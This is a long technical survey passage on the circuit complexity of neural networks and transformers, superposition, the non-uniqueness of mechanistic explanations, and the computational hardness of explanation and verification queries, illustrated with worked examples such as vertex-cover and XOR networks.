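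Maass solved this by moving the weights backwards through the network. For any positive c, c · relu(z) = relu(cz), so a positive weight on a neuron's output can be moved inside the neuron. For example, 3 · relu(x1 − 0.5x2) = relu(3x1 − 1.5x2). Repeating this from the output back to the first layer leaves only −1, 0 and 1 as weights between hidden neurons. The remaining weights and the biases enter the inequalities linearly, so Cramer's rule applies again and yields fractions with polynomially many digits. Threshold circuits can do the arithmetic on these fractions in constant depth, so the simulated network computes a function in TC⁰ if its depth is constant.

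Moving weights backwards works only if each neuron feeds a single other neuron, so Maass first copies the neurons that feed several. The theorem is about shallow networks. Copying may expand a network with s neurons and depth d to about 1.5 · sᵈ⁻¹ neurons. With 100 neurons, that is 15,000 at depth 3 but more than 10¹⁸ at depth 10.

### Smooth activation functions

Maass also proved a version for activation functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Products of weights are unavoidable there, so his proof treats each product as a separate unknown. The solution may assign "weight 1 times weight 2" a value that differs from the product of the values it assigns to weight 1 and weight 2. It therefore doesn't provide working weights for the original network, but it does give a threshold circuit that computes the same function on bits.

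The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is not made of polynomial pieces, so the theorem does not cover it, though Maass's result does cover approximations to it made of polynomial pieces of any fixed degree. Some restriction on the activation function is necessary. Maass cites a construction by Sontag of a smooth, steadily increasing activation function with which a network of size 2 can compute any Boolean function, given large enough weights. Most Boolean functions have no small Boolean circuit, so these networks cannot all be translated into circuits of polynomial size.

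Networks and circuits match again when the weights are restricted. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag showed that, for a broad family of activation functions, networks of constant depth and polynomial size compute only functions in TC⁰ if their weights are at most polynomially large and their outputs for "yes" and "no" are clearly separated. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) accordingly describes TC⁰ as the class of constant-depth neural networks with polynomial size and polynomially bounded weights.

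According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unclear whether polynomial-size Boolean circuits of any depth can simulate sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights. The paper proves an analogue of Muroga's bound, but only for depth two. It also shows that sigmoids can save neurons. Threshold circuits need a number of gates proportional to n to decide whether two lists of n bits have an odd number of positions where both contain a 1, while a sigmoid network needs only on the order of √(n log n) neurons. This saving doesn't rule out a polynomial translation, but nobody has shown whether larger savings are possible.

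### Rounding and transformers

Computers store every activation with a limited number of digits, which turns any activation function into a step function. Threshold gates can compute a step function directly. If a neuron's output can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, then four gates can test whether it has reached each of the four nonzero levels, and the neuron's value is the number of gates that output 1, divided by four. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy* (2021) proves that threshold circuits can simulate networks with such discretised activations with a moderate increase in size, depth and weight. The resulting circuit reproduces the hardware's rounding errors, so near a decision boundary its output may differ from what the same weights would give in exact arithmetic.

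Precision matters most in recent work on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position first takes a weighted average of values from other positions, which is called attention. It then applies a small network to the result. Researchers ask which problems a transformer of constant depth can solve as the number n of tokens grows.

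The answer depends on how many bits the transformer has for each number. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) covers two cases for one forward pass, a single run from the input to the next token. With on the order of log n bits per number, the transformer can only compute functions in TC⁰. With a constant number of bits, it can only compute functions in AC⁰, the class that AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs can compute in constant depth and polynomial size. The extra bits matter for counting. To tell whether more than half of 1,000 tokens are ones by averaging them, the transformer must distinguish 0.500 from 0.501, which takes about 10 binary digits. Longer sequences need more digits, and AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority.

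These statements are about families with a separate circuit for each input length, so they need a rule about how the circuits are related. Without one, as Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, a family could solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. A designer could build into the circuit for inputs of N ones whether the Nth computer program eventually halts. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring one simple algorithm to construct all the circuits. *Ceiling of a Task* states its results without such a condition. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) states the TC⁰ result with one, requiring that the algorithm use only logarithmic memory. The uniform version is the useful one for explanation queries, because a transfer argument needs an algorithm that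 can build the threshold circuit.

Most of these results are upper bounds, showing that threshold circuits can simulate transformers but not the reverse. Svete and colleagues obtain exact matches by padding the input with polynomially many blank tokens, which gives the transformer room for parallel computation. With logarithmic-memory uniformity, padded transformers of constant depth compute exactly AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly TC⁰ at logarithmic precision. Increasing precision beyond logarithmic or widening the layers adds no power. Repeating a block of layers does, as extra depth does for threshold circuits.

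Ordinary transformers have no such padding, and they don't necessarily learn everything they could compute. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments on small trained models and large language models. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ theory predicts that it is easy, but the small transformers failed to fit even their training data. Being in TC⁰ means only that the known limits do not rule a task out. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy.

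Writing a transformer as a constant-depth threshold circuit doesn't make it easy to explain either. Satisfiability is NP-complete even for depth-2 circuits that are an AND of ORs, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can be as hard to query as any other Boolean circuit.

Language models often generate intermediate tokens before they answer, and each new token requires another forward pass. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer can simulate any computation this way if it takes enough steps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a number of steps proportional to log n is not enough to compute anything outside TC⁰. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length. A threshold circuit can check them all in parallel, testing whether every token in a text is a valid next step and whether the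 text ends in acceptance. It then takes the OR of the results, and the whole check adds only two layers.

A polynomial number of texts can still be very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten generated steps, there are 10⁵⁰ texts to check. For longer reasoning, one would instead chain copies of the Boolean circuit for a single pass. If the model always picks its most likely token, a run of polynomially many steps still has a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, but the circuit's depth grows with the number of steps.

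### Outputs that must be exact

So far a threshold has turned the network's output into a bit. Without the threshold, the match with circuits can fail even on binary inputs. Krishnan and Mossel study networks that must output an exact product with one factor per input bit. The ith factor is 1 if xi = 0 and the square root of the ith prime number if xi = 1. For example, the three-bit input (1, 0, 1) gives √2 · 1 · √5 = √10.

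A deep network multiplies the factors one at a time. If a is the product so far and the next factor is θ(0) or θ(1), depending on the bit x, then the next product is

relu(aθ(0) − Mx) + relu(aθ(1) − M(1 − x))

where M is a number large enough to push the unwanted term below 0. When x = 0, for instance, the second sum is negative and only aθ(0) survives. The network has n + 1 layers and constant width.

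A shallow network needs to be very wide. Each path from the input to the output contributes the product of its weights when all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise, so the output is a sum of some of these fixed path products. A network of width w and depth d has on the order of wᵈ paths. The 2ⁿ possible outputs, such as 1, √2, √3 and √6 for two bits, are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Generating them all takes at least 2ⁿ path products, so wᵈ must be at least on the order of 2ⁿ. For 100 bits and depth 5, this means a width of about a million.

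Krishnan and Mossel also point out that a TC⁰ circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the product. Constant depth is therefore enough for any usable accuracy, and the difficulty comes entirely from the infinitely many remaining digits. They also show that a similar result for networks with a thresholded output and weights of polynomial length would prove that some explicit function is outside TC⁰, which complexity theorists have tried and failed to do for decades. The theorem therefore does not weaken the translation for classifiers on bits.

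### Inputs between 0 and 1

Converting a network to a circuit is harder when its inputs are real numbers. Mukherjee and Basu (2017) give a small example in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*. A single hidden layer can compute any function of bits if it is large enough. But a single hidden layer followed by a weighted sum cannot compute max(0, x1, x2) for all real x1 and x2, however large the layer is. On bits, this function is OR, and relu(x1) + relu(x2 − x1) computes it. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, the same formula gives 2 instead of 1.

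In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) warn that results about threshold circuits do not automatically carry over to networks. Their main example is depth. Nobody knows whether polynomial-size threshold circuits become more powerful when their depth can grow with the input size. Matus Telgarsky proved in 2016 that greater depth does make networks with real inputs more powerful.

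His function is a sawtooth. The formula relu(2z) − relu(4z − 2) makes one tooth, rising from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½ and falling back to 0 at z = 1. Each time the formula is applied to its own output, the number of teeth doubles, because the first tooth covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. A network with about k layers and constant width can apply the formula k times, which produces 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth. A much shallower network of polynomial width has too few straight pieces to approximate this sawtooth.

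The proof uses inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which a threshold circuit never receives. At z = 0 and z = 1 the sawtooth is 0 after every round, so on a single input bit the function is constant and a network with no hidden neurons can compute it.

Vardi and colleagues also found conditions under which the connection to circuits does hold. They call a function benign if its output changes at most polynomially fast as the input changes and if an algorithm can compute it in exponential time. The sawtooth isn't benign, because its slope is 2ᵏ. Finding a benign function that no polynomial-size network of depth 4 can approximate would settle a long-standing open problem about threshold circuits of depth 2. To prove this, they build a network that rounds each input to a few binary digits, which barely affects a slowly changing function, then runs a threshold circuit on those digits and converts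 the answer back into a number.

This approximation is good on average but not everywhere. A ReLU network is continuous and can't jump from one rounded value to the next, so the rounding fails in thin zones. These failures hardly matter for predictions, but a single exceptional input can change the answer to an explanation query.

### The triangle network with continuous inputs

The triangle network outputs 1 exactly when relu(1 − xu − xv) is 0 for all three edges uv. When the inputs are bits, reaching an output of 1 from (0, 0, 0) requires flipping two of them, because the triangle's smallest vertex cover has two vertices.

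Now let the inputs take any value from 0 to 1, and let the cost be the total change, x1 + x2 + x3. The output is 1 exactly when

x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 + x3 ≥ 1 and x2 + x3 ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(x1 + x2 + x3) ≥ 3, so the total change is at least 1.5. The input (½, ½, ½) achieves this minimum. The answer has dropped from 2 to 1.5 and is no longer the size of a vertex cover.

Minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The same holds for the network of any other graph, so the reduction from Vertex Cover no longer proves that minimising this sum is hard. The minimum can be much smaller than the size of the smallest vertex cover. For a graph of 100 vertices with an edge between every pair, the smallest vertex cover has 99 vertices, while setting every input to ½ gives a sum of only 50.

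The effect depends on how one measures a change:

| Cost of a change | Triangle, bits | Triangle, values from 0 to 1 | Any graph, values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | 2 | 2 | NP-hard |
| Total change | 2 | 1.5 | Polynomial time |
| Largest change to one input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 if there is an edge |

The query stays hard if we count the changed inputs, because every edge still needs at least one nonzero end, so the changed inputs form a vertex cover. If we instead measure only the largest single change, setting every input to ½ is always optimal, so the query is trivial.

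### How hardness returns

The query may be easy for these networks without being easy for all networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proved that the smallest total change is hard even to approximate for inputs between 0 and 1. Other hardness proofs concern verification, the problem of deciding whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by reduction from 3-SAT. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in that argument and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

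To reduce a problem about bits to one about real numbers, a proof has to make values such as ½ useless. Extra neurons can do this. Consider

b(x) = relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½

For x between 0 and 1, b(x) is 0 if x is a bit and negative otherwise, with its lowest value, −½, at x = ½. Suppose we add b(x1) + b(x2) + b(x3) to the sum that goes into the triangle network's output step. No term in this sum can be positive, so the output is 1 only if every term is 0, which means the inputs are bits and form a vertex cover. The input (½, ½, ½) now gives step(−1.5) = 0, while (1, 1, 0) still gives 1. The smallest total change is 2 again.

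The same addition works for every graph, adds two neurons per vertex, and keeps the network at one hidden layer. Finding the smallest total change is therefore NP-hard for these networks, even though their inputs are continuous.

The network outputs 1 only at isolated points, which no realistic classifier would do, but the problem stays hard if we relax this slightly. If we raise the output neuron's bias by ¼, the network also accepts some inputs close to a vertex cover, but none whose distances from the nearest bits add up to more than ¼. The smallest total change is then at most ¼ less than the size of the smallest vertex cover, so rounding it up still gives the exact size.

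Verification is also in NP for continuous inputs, at least when linear inequalities define the two regions. A list of which hidden neurons are active can serve as a short proof of a "yes", even when the input itself has endless digits. Once the list is fixed, each ReLU either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0, so the network is linear and a linear program can check whether a suitable input exists. The original triangle network outputs 1 only when all its hidden neurons are inactive, so there is only one list to check. After the addition, each input can be on either side of ½, so a graph with n vertices has up to 2ⁿ lists.

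## Does a trained network contain a circuit that explains it?

Every ReLU network with fractional weights that classifies bits has an equivalent Boolean circuit. Translating the network into a circuit does not prove the stronger claim that the network works like a Boolean circuit inside, with neurons acting as gates.

### The same function without the same parts

One of the networks for Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) computes Φ correctly on all eight inputs with two hidden neurons, relu(z + 1) and relu(z), where z = x1 + x2 − 2x3. On both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), z is 0, so relu(z + 1) is 1 and relu(z) is 0. In the Boolean circuit for Φ, however, the AND gate outputs 0 on the first of these inputs and 1 on the second, and the NOT gate outputs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The network therefore contains neither gate, because the values of its hidden neurons don't determine the output of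 either one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define what it means for a network's parts to match a Boolean circuit. A mapping assigns each gate a group of neurons and a rule that turns their activations into 0 or 1. The mapping is consistent if running the network one step and then applying the rule always gives the same result as applying the rule first and then computing the gate. Such a mapping is easy to find for the network for Φ with three hidden neurons, because one neuron outputs x1 AND x2 and another outputs NOT x3.

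The general translation from networks to Boolean circuits also produces a circuit that loosely matches the network, since it replaces each neuron with a block of adders and multipliers. But it does this for any network, even one with random weights. The circuit only restates the network's arithmetic in binary, so it isn't simpler than the network, as an explanation should be.

### Compiling trained networks

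When a network's inputs are bits and all its neurons apply step functions, the neurons are gates. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih and colleagues turned trained networks of this kind into Boolean circuits.

They began with single neurons. One of their examples outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Checking the eight possible inputs shows that when C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 if either A or B is 1, or both are. When C is 1, it outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1.

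A neuron with many inputs has too many cases to check one by one, so the method goes through the inputs in order and keeps a running total. Earlier inputs affect the output only through this total. For example, if Φ is a single neuron with weights 1, 1 and −2, setting the first two bits to (0, 1) or (1, 0) gives a total of 1, so the method merges the two cases. The result is a decision diagram, in which the value of each bit determines which of two arrows to follow, until the path reaches an output of 0 or 1. For n inputs and whole-number weights, the diagram's size is at most proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

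Other weights need scaling and rounding first, and every extra decimal digit makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. The neurons were about 97.8 per cent accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent accurate with two. With five digits, memory ran out in all ten runs.

Wiring the neurons' circuits together gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network, but questions about it can still be hard. Shi and colleagues therefore rebuilt it as a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a Boolean circuit that obeys strict rules. Among other things, the inputs of an AND gate must not share variables, and no two inputs of an OR gate may be 1 at the same time. The usual circuit for Φ breaks the OR rule, because on (1, 1, 0) both sides of the OR are 1. This version obeys both rules:

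Φ = (NOT x3) OR (x3 AND x1 AND x2)

The left side of Φ is true on four inputs and the right side on one. No input makes both sides true, so we can add the two counts to find that Φ is true on five inputs, without writing out a truth table.

The compiler builds an SDD for each gate out of the SDDs for its inputs. Each step takes polynomial time, but the SDDs can grow each time, so a long series of steps can take exponential time. If compilation were always fast, counting satisfying inputs would be easy for every Boolean circuit.

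Shi and colleagues compiled small networks, each of which distinguished two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each network had a layer of 49 neurons connected to 3-by-3 patches of the image, a layer of nine neurons, and one output neuron. They trained the networks with sigmoid activations and then replaced these with step functions. No neuron had more than nine inputs, so they could compile each neuron exactly, without rounding.

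They do not report how many gates the circuits had before the SDD stage. A network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74 per cent accuracy became an SDD of 5,900 nodes. Two networks that distinguished 1s from 2s became SDDs of 1,298 and 203 nodes, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

Shi and colleagues could now answer exactly questions that would otherwise involve all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For the minimum-change query, they computed the smallest number of pixels that must be flipped to change the output. Averaged over every possible image, this number was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second, although their accuracies were close (98.18 and 96.93 per cent). On real test images, the averages were only 4.47 and 2.61.

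Shi and colleagues also found smallest sufficient reasons. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the output "0", so they could fill in the other 253 to look like a 1 and the network still output "0". From the SDD, they found that some pixels never affected the output, and they traced one block of these to a neuron in the second layer whose value made no difference to the result.

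In these networks, the circuit before the SDD stage matches the network neuron by neuron, but the SDD preserves only the network's input-output function. The circuit can match each neuron because Shi and colleagues chose step functions, which make every neuron output a bit. Neurons in ordinary ReLU networks are not limited to outputting bits.

### More features than neurons

In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a network detects, such as a curve in an image. A layer represents features in superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across the layer, and most neurons belong to several patterns.

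Superposition works only if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an example with three features and two neurons. The features' directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other. If only the first feature is active, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns these into the correct values 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are active, the directions cancel out and both neurons output 0, the same as when no feature is active.

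Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network can compute with features stored this way in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They considered a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among m features. Translating the Boolean circuit gate by gate takes one neuron per pair, or about m²/2 neurons.

Their construction shares the neurons by connecting each one to a random set of features. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs a positive number when at least two features in its set are active. To find the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, every one of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs a positive number only when its set contains another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, so the average stays close to 0.

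*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute a chosen list of G ANDs in a given order, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. The construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons and routes its two inputs there. These sets overlap, which creates noise that further layers remove. The table ignores constant factors.

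| Source | What the network computes | Neurons | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs of m features, given as separate bits | (log m)⁸/ε² suffice | Up to ε in each AND |
| Hänni and colleagues | The same, with the inputs in superposition | √m/ε² suffice, up to log factors | Up to ε in each AND |
| Hänni and colleagues | A Boolean circuit with m gates per layer, at most s of them outputting 1 | m^(2/3) · s² per layer suffice, up to log factors | A negligible fraction of inputs |
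| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of G ANDs, with at most two active features | √G · log G suffice | None |
| Adler and Shavit | The same | At least √(G log G) | A fixed fraction of inputs, below one half |

The first two rows assume a fixed limit on the number of active features. Adler and Shavit can allow v active features, but this multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2ᵛ · log m.

In every row, the number of neurons per gate falls towards 0 as the task grows, but sharing neurons may only reduce the total when the task is enormous. For m = 1 million features, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts (log m)⁸ at about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion. With an error limit of ε = 0.1, however, the formula gives 2.5 trillion, so sharing would use more neurons than one per pair unless the constant factor is small.

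The lower bound comes from counting. A million different ANDs can be listed in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. With 8-bit weights, an error-free network needs at least about 2.3 million weights, which would fit in a single layer 1,520 neurons wide. So counting doesn't rule out a network that computes more than 600 gates per neuron, but it doesn't show how to build one.

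Hänni and colleagues can go below this bound because they compute one fixed set of ANDs, so the weights don't have to record which set it is. For longer computations, their construction is weaker than Adler and Shavit's. A layer of d neurons can simulate about d^1.5 gates, compared with nearly d² for Adler and Shavit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that Hänni and colleagues pass approximate values from layer to layer, while Adler and Shavit threshold them after each stage to get exact bits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that exactness alone can't explain the difference in gate counts, since rounding an approximate value with an error below one half also gives the exact bit. It also notes that Hänni and colleagues only sketch the proof for deep circuits.

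Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, ask how many dimensions the stored vector needs if a separate threshold gate reads each AND. Suppose there are a million features, ten are active at a time, and each gate's threshold lies halfway between the sums it should receive for one and for two active features. Their formulas then give about 2,600 dimensions for all 500 billion pairs if the expected number of errors must approach 0, and about 2,200 if all the outputs only have to be right with high probability. Choosing the best threshold lowers these numbers to about 1,500 and 1,400. The two requirements differ because many gates use the same feature. On a rare input, one badly distorted feature can make thousands of gates fail together, which greatly raises the expected number of errors but hardly changes the probability that all the outputs are right.

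### What training finds

These constructions show that using one neuron per gate takes more neurons than necessary when features are sparse, so there is no reason to expect training to produce that arrangement. They don't show whether training produces anything like the constructions themselves, and the evidence on that question comes from toy networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a dispute about networks with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their network had a lower error than one that applied the ReLU perfectly to 50 features and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that the setup had accidentally mixed the features into the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

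Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean target. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With an error measure that penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. So whether a network shares neurons among features can depend on the error measure used in training.

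For logic gates, *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense solutions in toy networks trained on all pairwise ANDs, although these networks had plenty of weights and were far from the theoretical limits. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit extracted logic from trained networks more directly. They trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs and used the signs of the weights to find the kind of routing that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

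Many neurons in large networks respond to several unrelated things, but this doesn't prove that the networks use superposition. Rotating a set of separate features can also produce such neurons, and they appear even in networks with spare capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

Finding a gate's value in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A researcher could find x1 AND x2 even in an untrained layer, because Hänni and colleagues proved that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, then for every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of its neurons approximates their AND.

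### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's behaviour and activations single out one logical explanation. They chose networks small enough to check every candidate.

A network of four hidden neurons shows how several explanations can arise. Suppose it computes XOR as

step(relu(x1 + x2) − 2relu(x1 + x2 − 1) + relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) − ½)

The first two neurons compute XOR as "at least one, but not both". The last two compute it as "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1". Either pair gives the right output when the other pair is deleted. Adding neurons to a working pair often keeps the output right, so six of the sixteen possible sets of hidden neurons compute XOR by themselves.

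Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then tested every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, by assigning one range of its activations to 0 and another to 1 so that the gates fit together consistently. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork.

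They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a logical formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could act as its gates. To test cause and effect, they replaced the activations of the neurons assigned to a gate with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed, and found 159 assignments of neurons to gates that passed every test, including some for both formulas.

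Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

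The search did not exclude subnetworks that contain other working subnetworks, so the 85 it found are not all independent. But it also missed any gate spread over several neurons, as in superposition, because it matched gates only to single neurons.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the response that several explanations do no harm if each of them predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable when the aim is only to predict outputs, but the explanations of the network with four hidden neurons are wrong about what happens when the network is changed. "At least one, but not both" implies that deleting relu(x1 + x2) should break the network, but the output stays correct on all four inputs. The other explanation implies that deleting relu(x1 + x2 − 1) should do nothing, but the output on (1, 1) becomes wrong.

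Preferring the smallest subnetwork does not help here, since both pairs have two neurons. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They see more promise in stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. Both pairs would fail such a test, and passing it would require a description of how they work together. That description would be less simple, but it would correctly predict the effects of the deletions. Méloux and colleagues also suggest judging explanations by several criteria at once, and allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as when two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

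Méloux and colleagues accept that a network with six hidden neurons differs greatly from a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons each. The three small layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one.

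The ambiguity affects only structural queries. All the readings of the XOR network have the same truth table, so the answer to any functional query, such as which inputs are enough to fix the output, doesn't depend on the reading.

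## How hard is it to explain a network's output by its inputs?

Most hardness results about explanations concern a single decision, where someone asks which features of an input x account for the network's output on x. These queries are functional, and how hard they are depends on the exact question.

### Four questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues illustrate several ways an editor could explain why an automatic system rejected an article. She might say that the article has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that these two features are a sufficient reason because the system rejects any article that has both. She might also say that the system accepts only 1 in 20 articles that cite nothing from the journal. This statement is about completions, the inputs that keep the values of some chosen features and can have any values for the others.

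Barceló and colleagues study four queries about a model and an input x:

- **Checking a sufficient reason:** does every completion of a given set of features get the same output as x?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Counting completions:** on how many completions of a given set does the model output 1?
- **Minimum change:** can flipping at most k bits of x change the output?

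At the input (1, 1, 0), where Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) outputs 1, we can answer the first three by listing completions:

| Fixed features | Completions | Completions with output 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| x1 = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x2 = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x3 = 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

As before, x3 = 0 is the smallest sufficient reason. Fixing only x1 = 1 is not sufficient, but the output stays the same with probability 3/4 if the other two bits are random. Changing the output requires flipping both x3 and one of x1 or x2.

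A set of features is sufficient exactly when flipping other features cannot change the output, so it must contain at least one feature from every set whose flipping would change the output. Here the smallest such sets of flips are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Fixing x3 blocks both, and so does fixing x1 and x2 together.

### Three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues compare ReLU networks with perceptrons and with decision diagrams in which no path tests the same bit twice, a class that includes decision trees.

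| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |

No query is easier for networks than for the other models. Neither perceptrons nor decision diagrams are easier overall, since each is easier on one query. The last row relies on the reduction from Vertex Cover described earlier. In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for the largest number of flips that leaves the output unchanged.

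Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a decision diagram. An algorithm can delete the arrows that contradict the fixed values and check which outputs a path can still reach. For a network, a false claim that some features are a sufficient reason can be refuted by giving values for the remaining features that change the output, so the query is in coNP. To show that it is also coNP-hard, Barceló and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a formula is true on every assignment. They turn the formula into a network and evaluate it on the all-zero input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when the formula is always true, so the query is hard even when no features are fixed.

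Counting is hard for networks because it is hard for formulas, but proving that it is hard for perceptrons takes a different argument. The proof starts from the problem of counting how many selections of n items weigh at most k in total. A perceptron with the items' weights and a bias of −(k + 1) outputs 1 on exactly the selections that weigh more than k. Subtracting the number of those selections from 2ⁿ gives the number that weigh at most k.

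This proof depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count the inputs that give the output 1 by using running totals, as Shi and colleagues did to compile neurons. For Φ as a perceptron with weights 1, 1 and −2, the total after x1 and x2 is 0 in one case, 1 in two cases and 2 in one case. With x3 = 0, all four cases give the output 1. With x3 = 1, only the case with total 2 gives the output 1, so the count is five. Small weights don't help with networks, because the networks that Lemma 13 builds from formulas already have small weights.

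### Finding the smallest sufficient reason

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's output is hard because there are 2ⁿ sets of features to consider, and checking even one of them is coNP-complete. For decision diagrams, checking a set is easy, but the number of sets is enough to make the query NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove this by encoding a graph in a decision tree so that a small sufficient reason exists exactly when a few vertices together have arrows to all the others.

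For networks, the query has the form "there is a set such that for all completions the output stays the same", which puts it in Σ₂ᵖ. To show that the query is as hard as any problem in that class, Barceló and colleagues use Shortest Implicant Core, which Christopher Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An instance is an OR of ANDs and a number k. The last AND is the core. Making all its parts true makes the whole formula true, and the problem is to decide whether making at most k of them true is enough.

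Φ with core x1 AND x2 and k = 1 is an instance. The answer is no because neither x1 = 1 nor x2 = 1 alone guarantees that Φ is true.

The obvious reduction can give the wrong answer for Φ. It turns the formula into a network, chooses an input that makes the core true, and looks for a sufficient reason with at most k features. The input must also include a value for x3, which is not in the core. If we choose (1, 1, 0), then x3 = 0 is a sufficient reason of size 1, so the result is incorrectly yes. Choosing x3 = 1 avoids this error, but for some formulas every choice fails.

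Barceló and colleagues solve this by making the variables outside the core too expensive to use. They take k + 1 copies of the formula, give each copy its own version of every variable outside the core, and join the copies with AND. With k = 1, Φ becomes

((x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3)) AND ((x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3′))

and the input becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). Now x3 = 0 makes only the left half true. Someone who wants to rely on these variables has to fix both x3 and x3′, which is one feature more than k allows. The answer is therefore no, as it should be.

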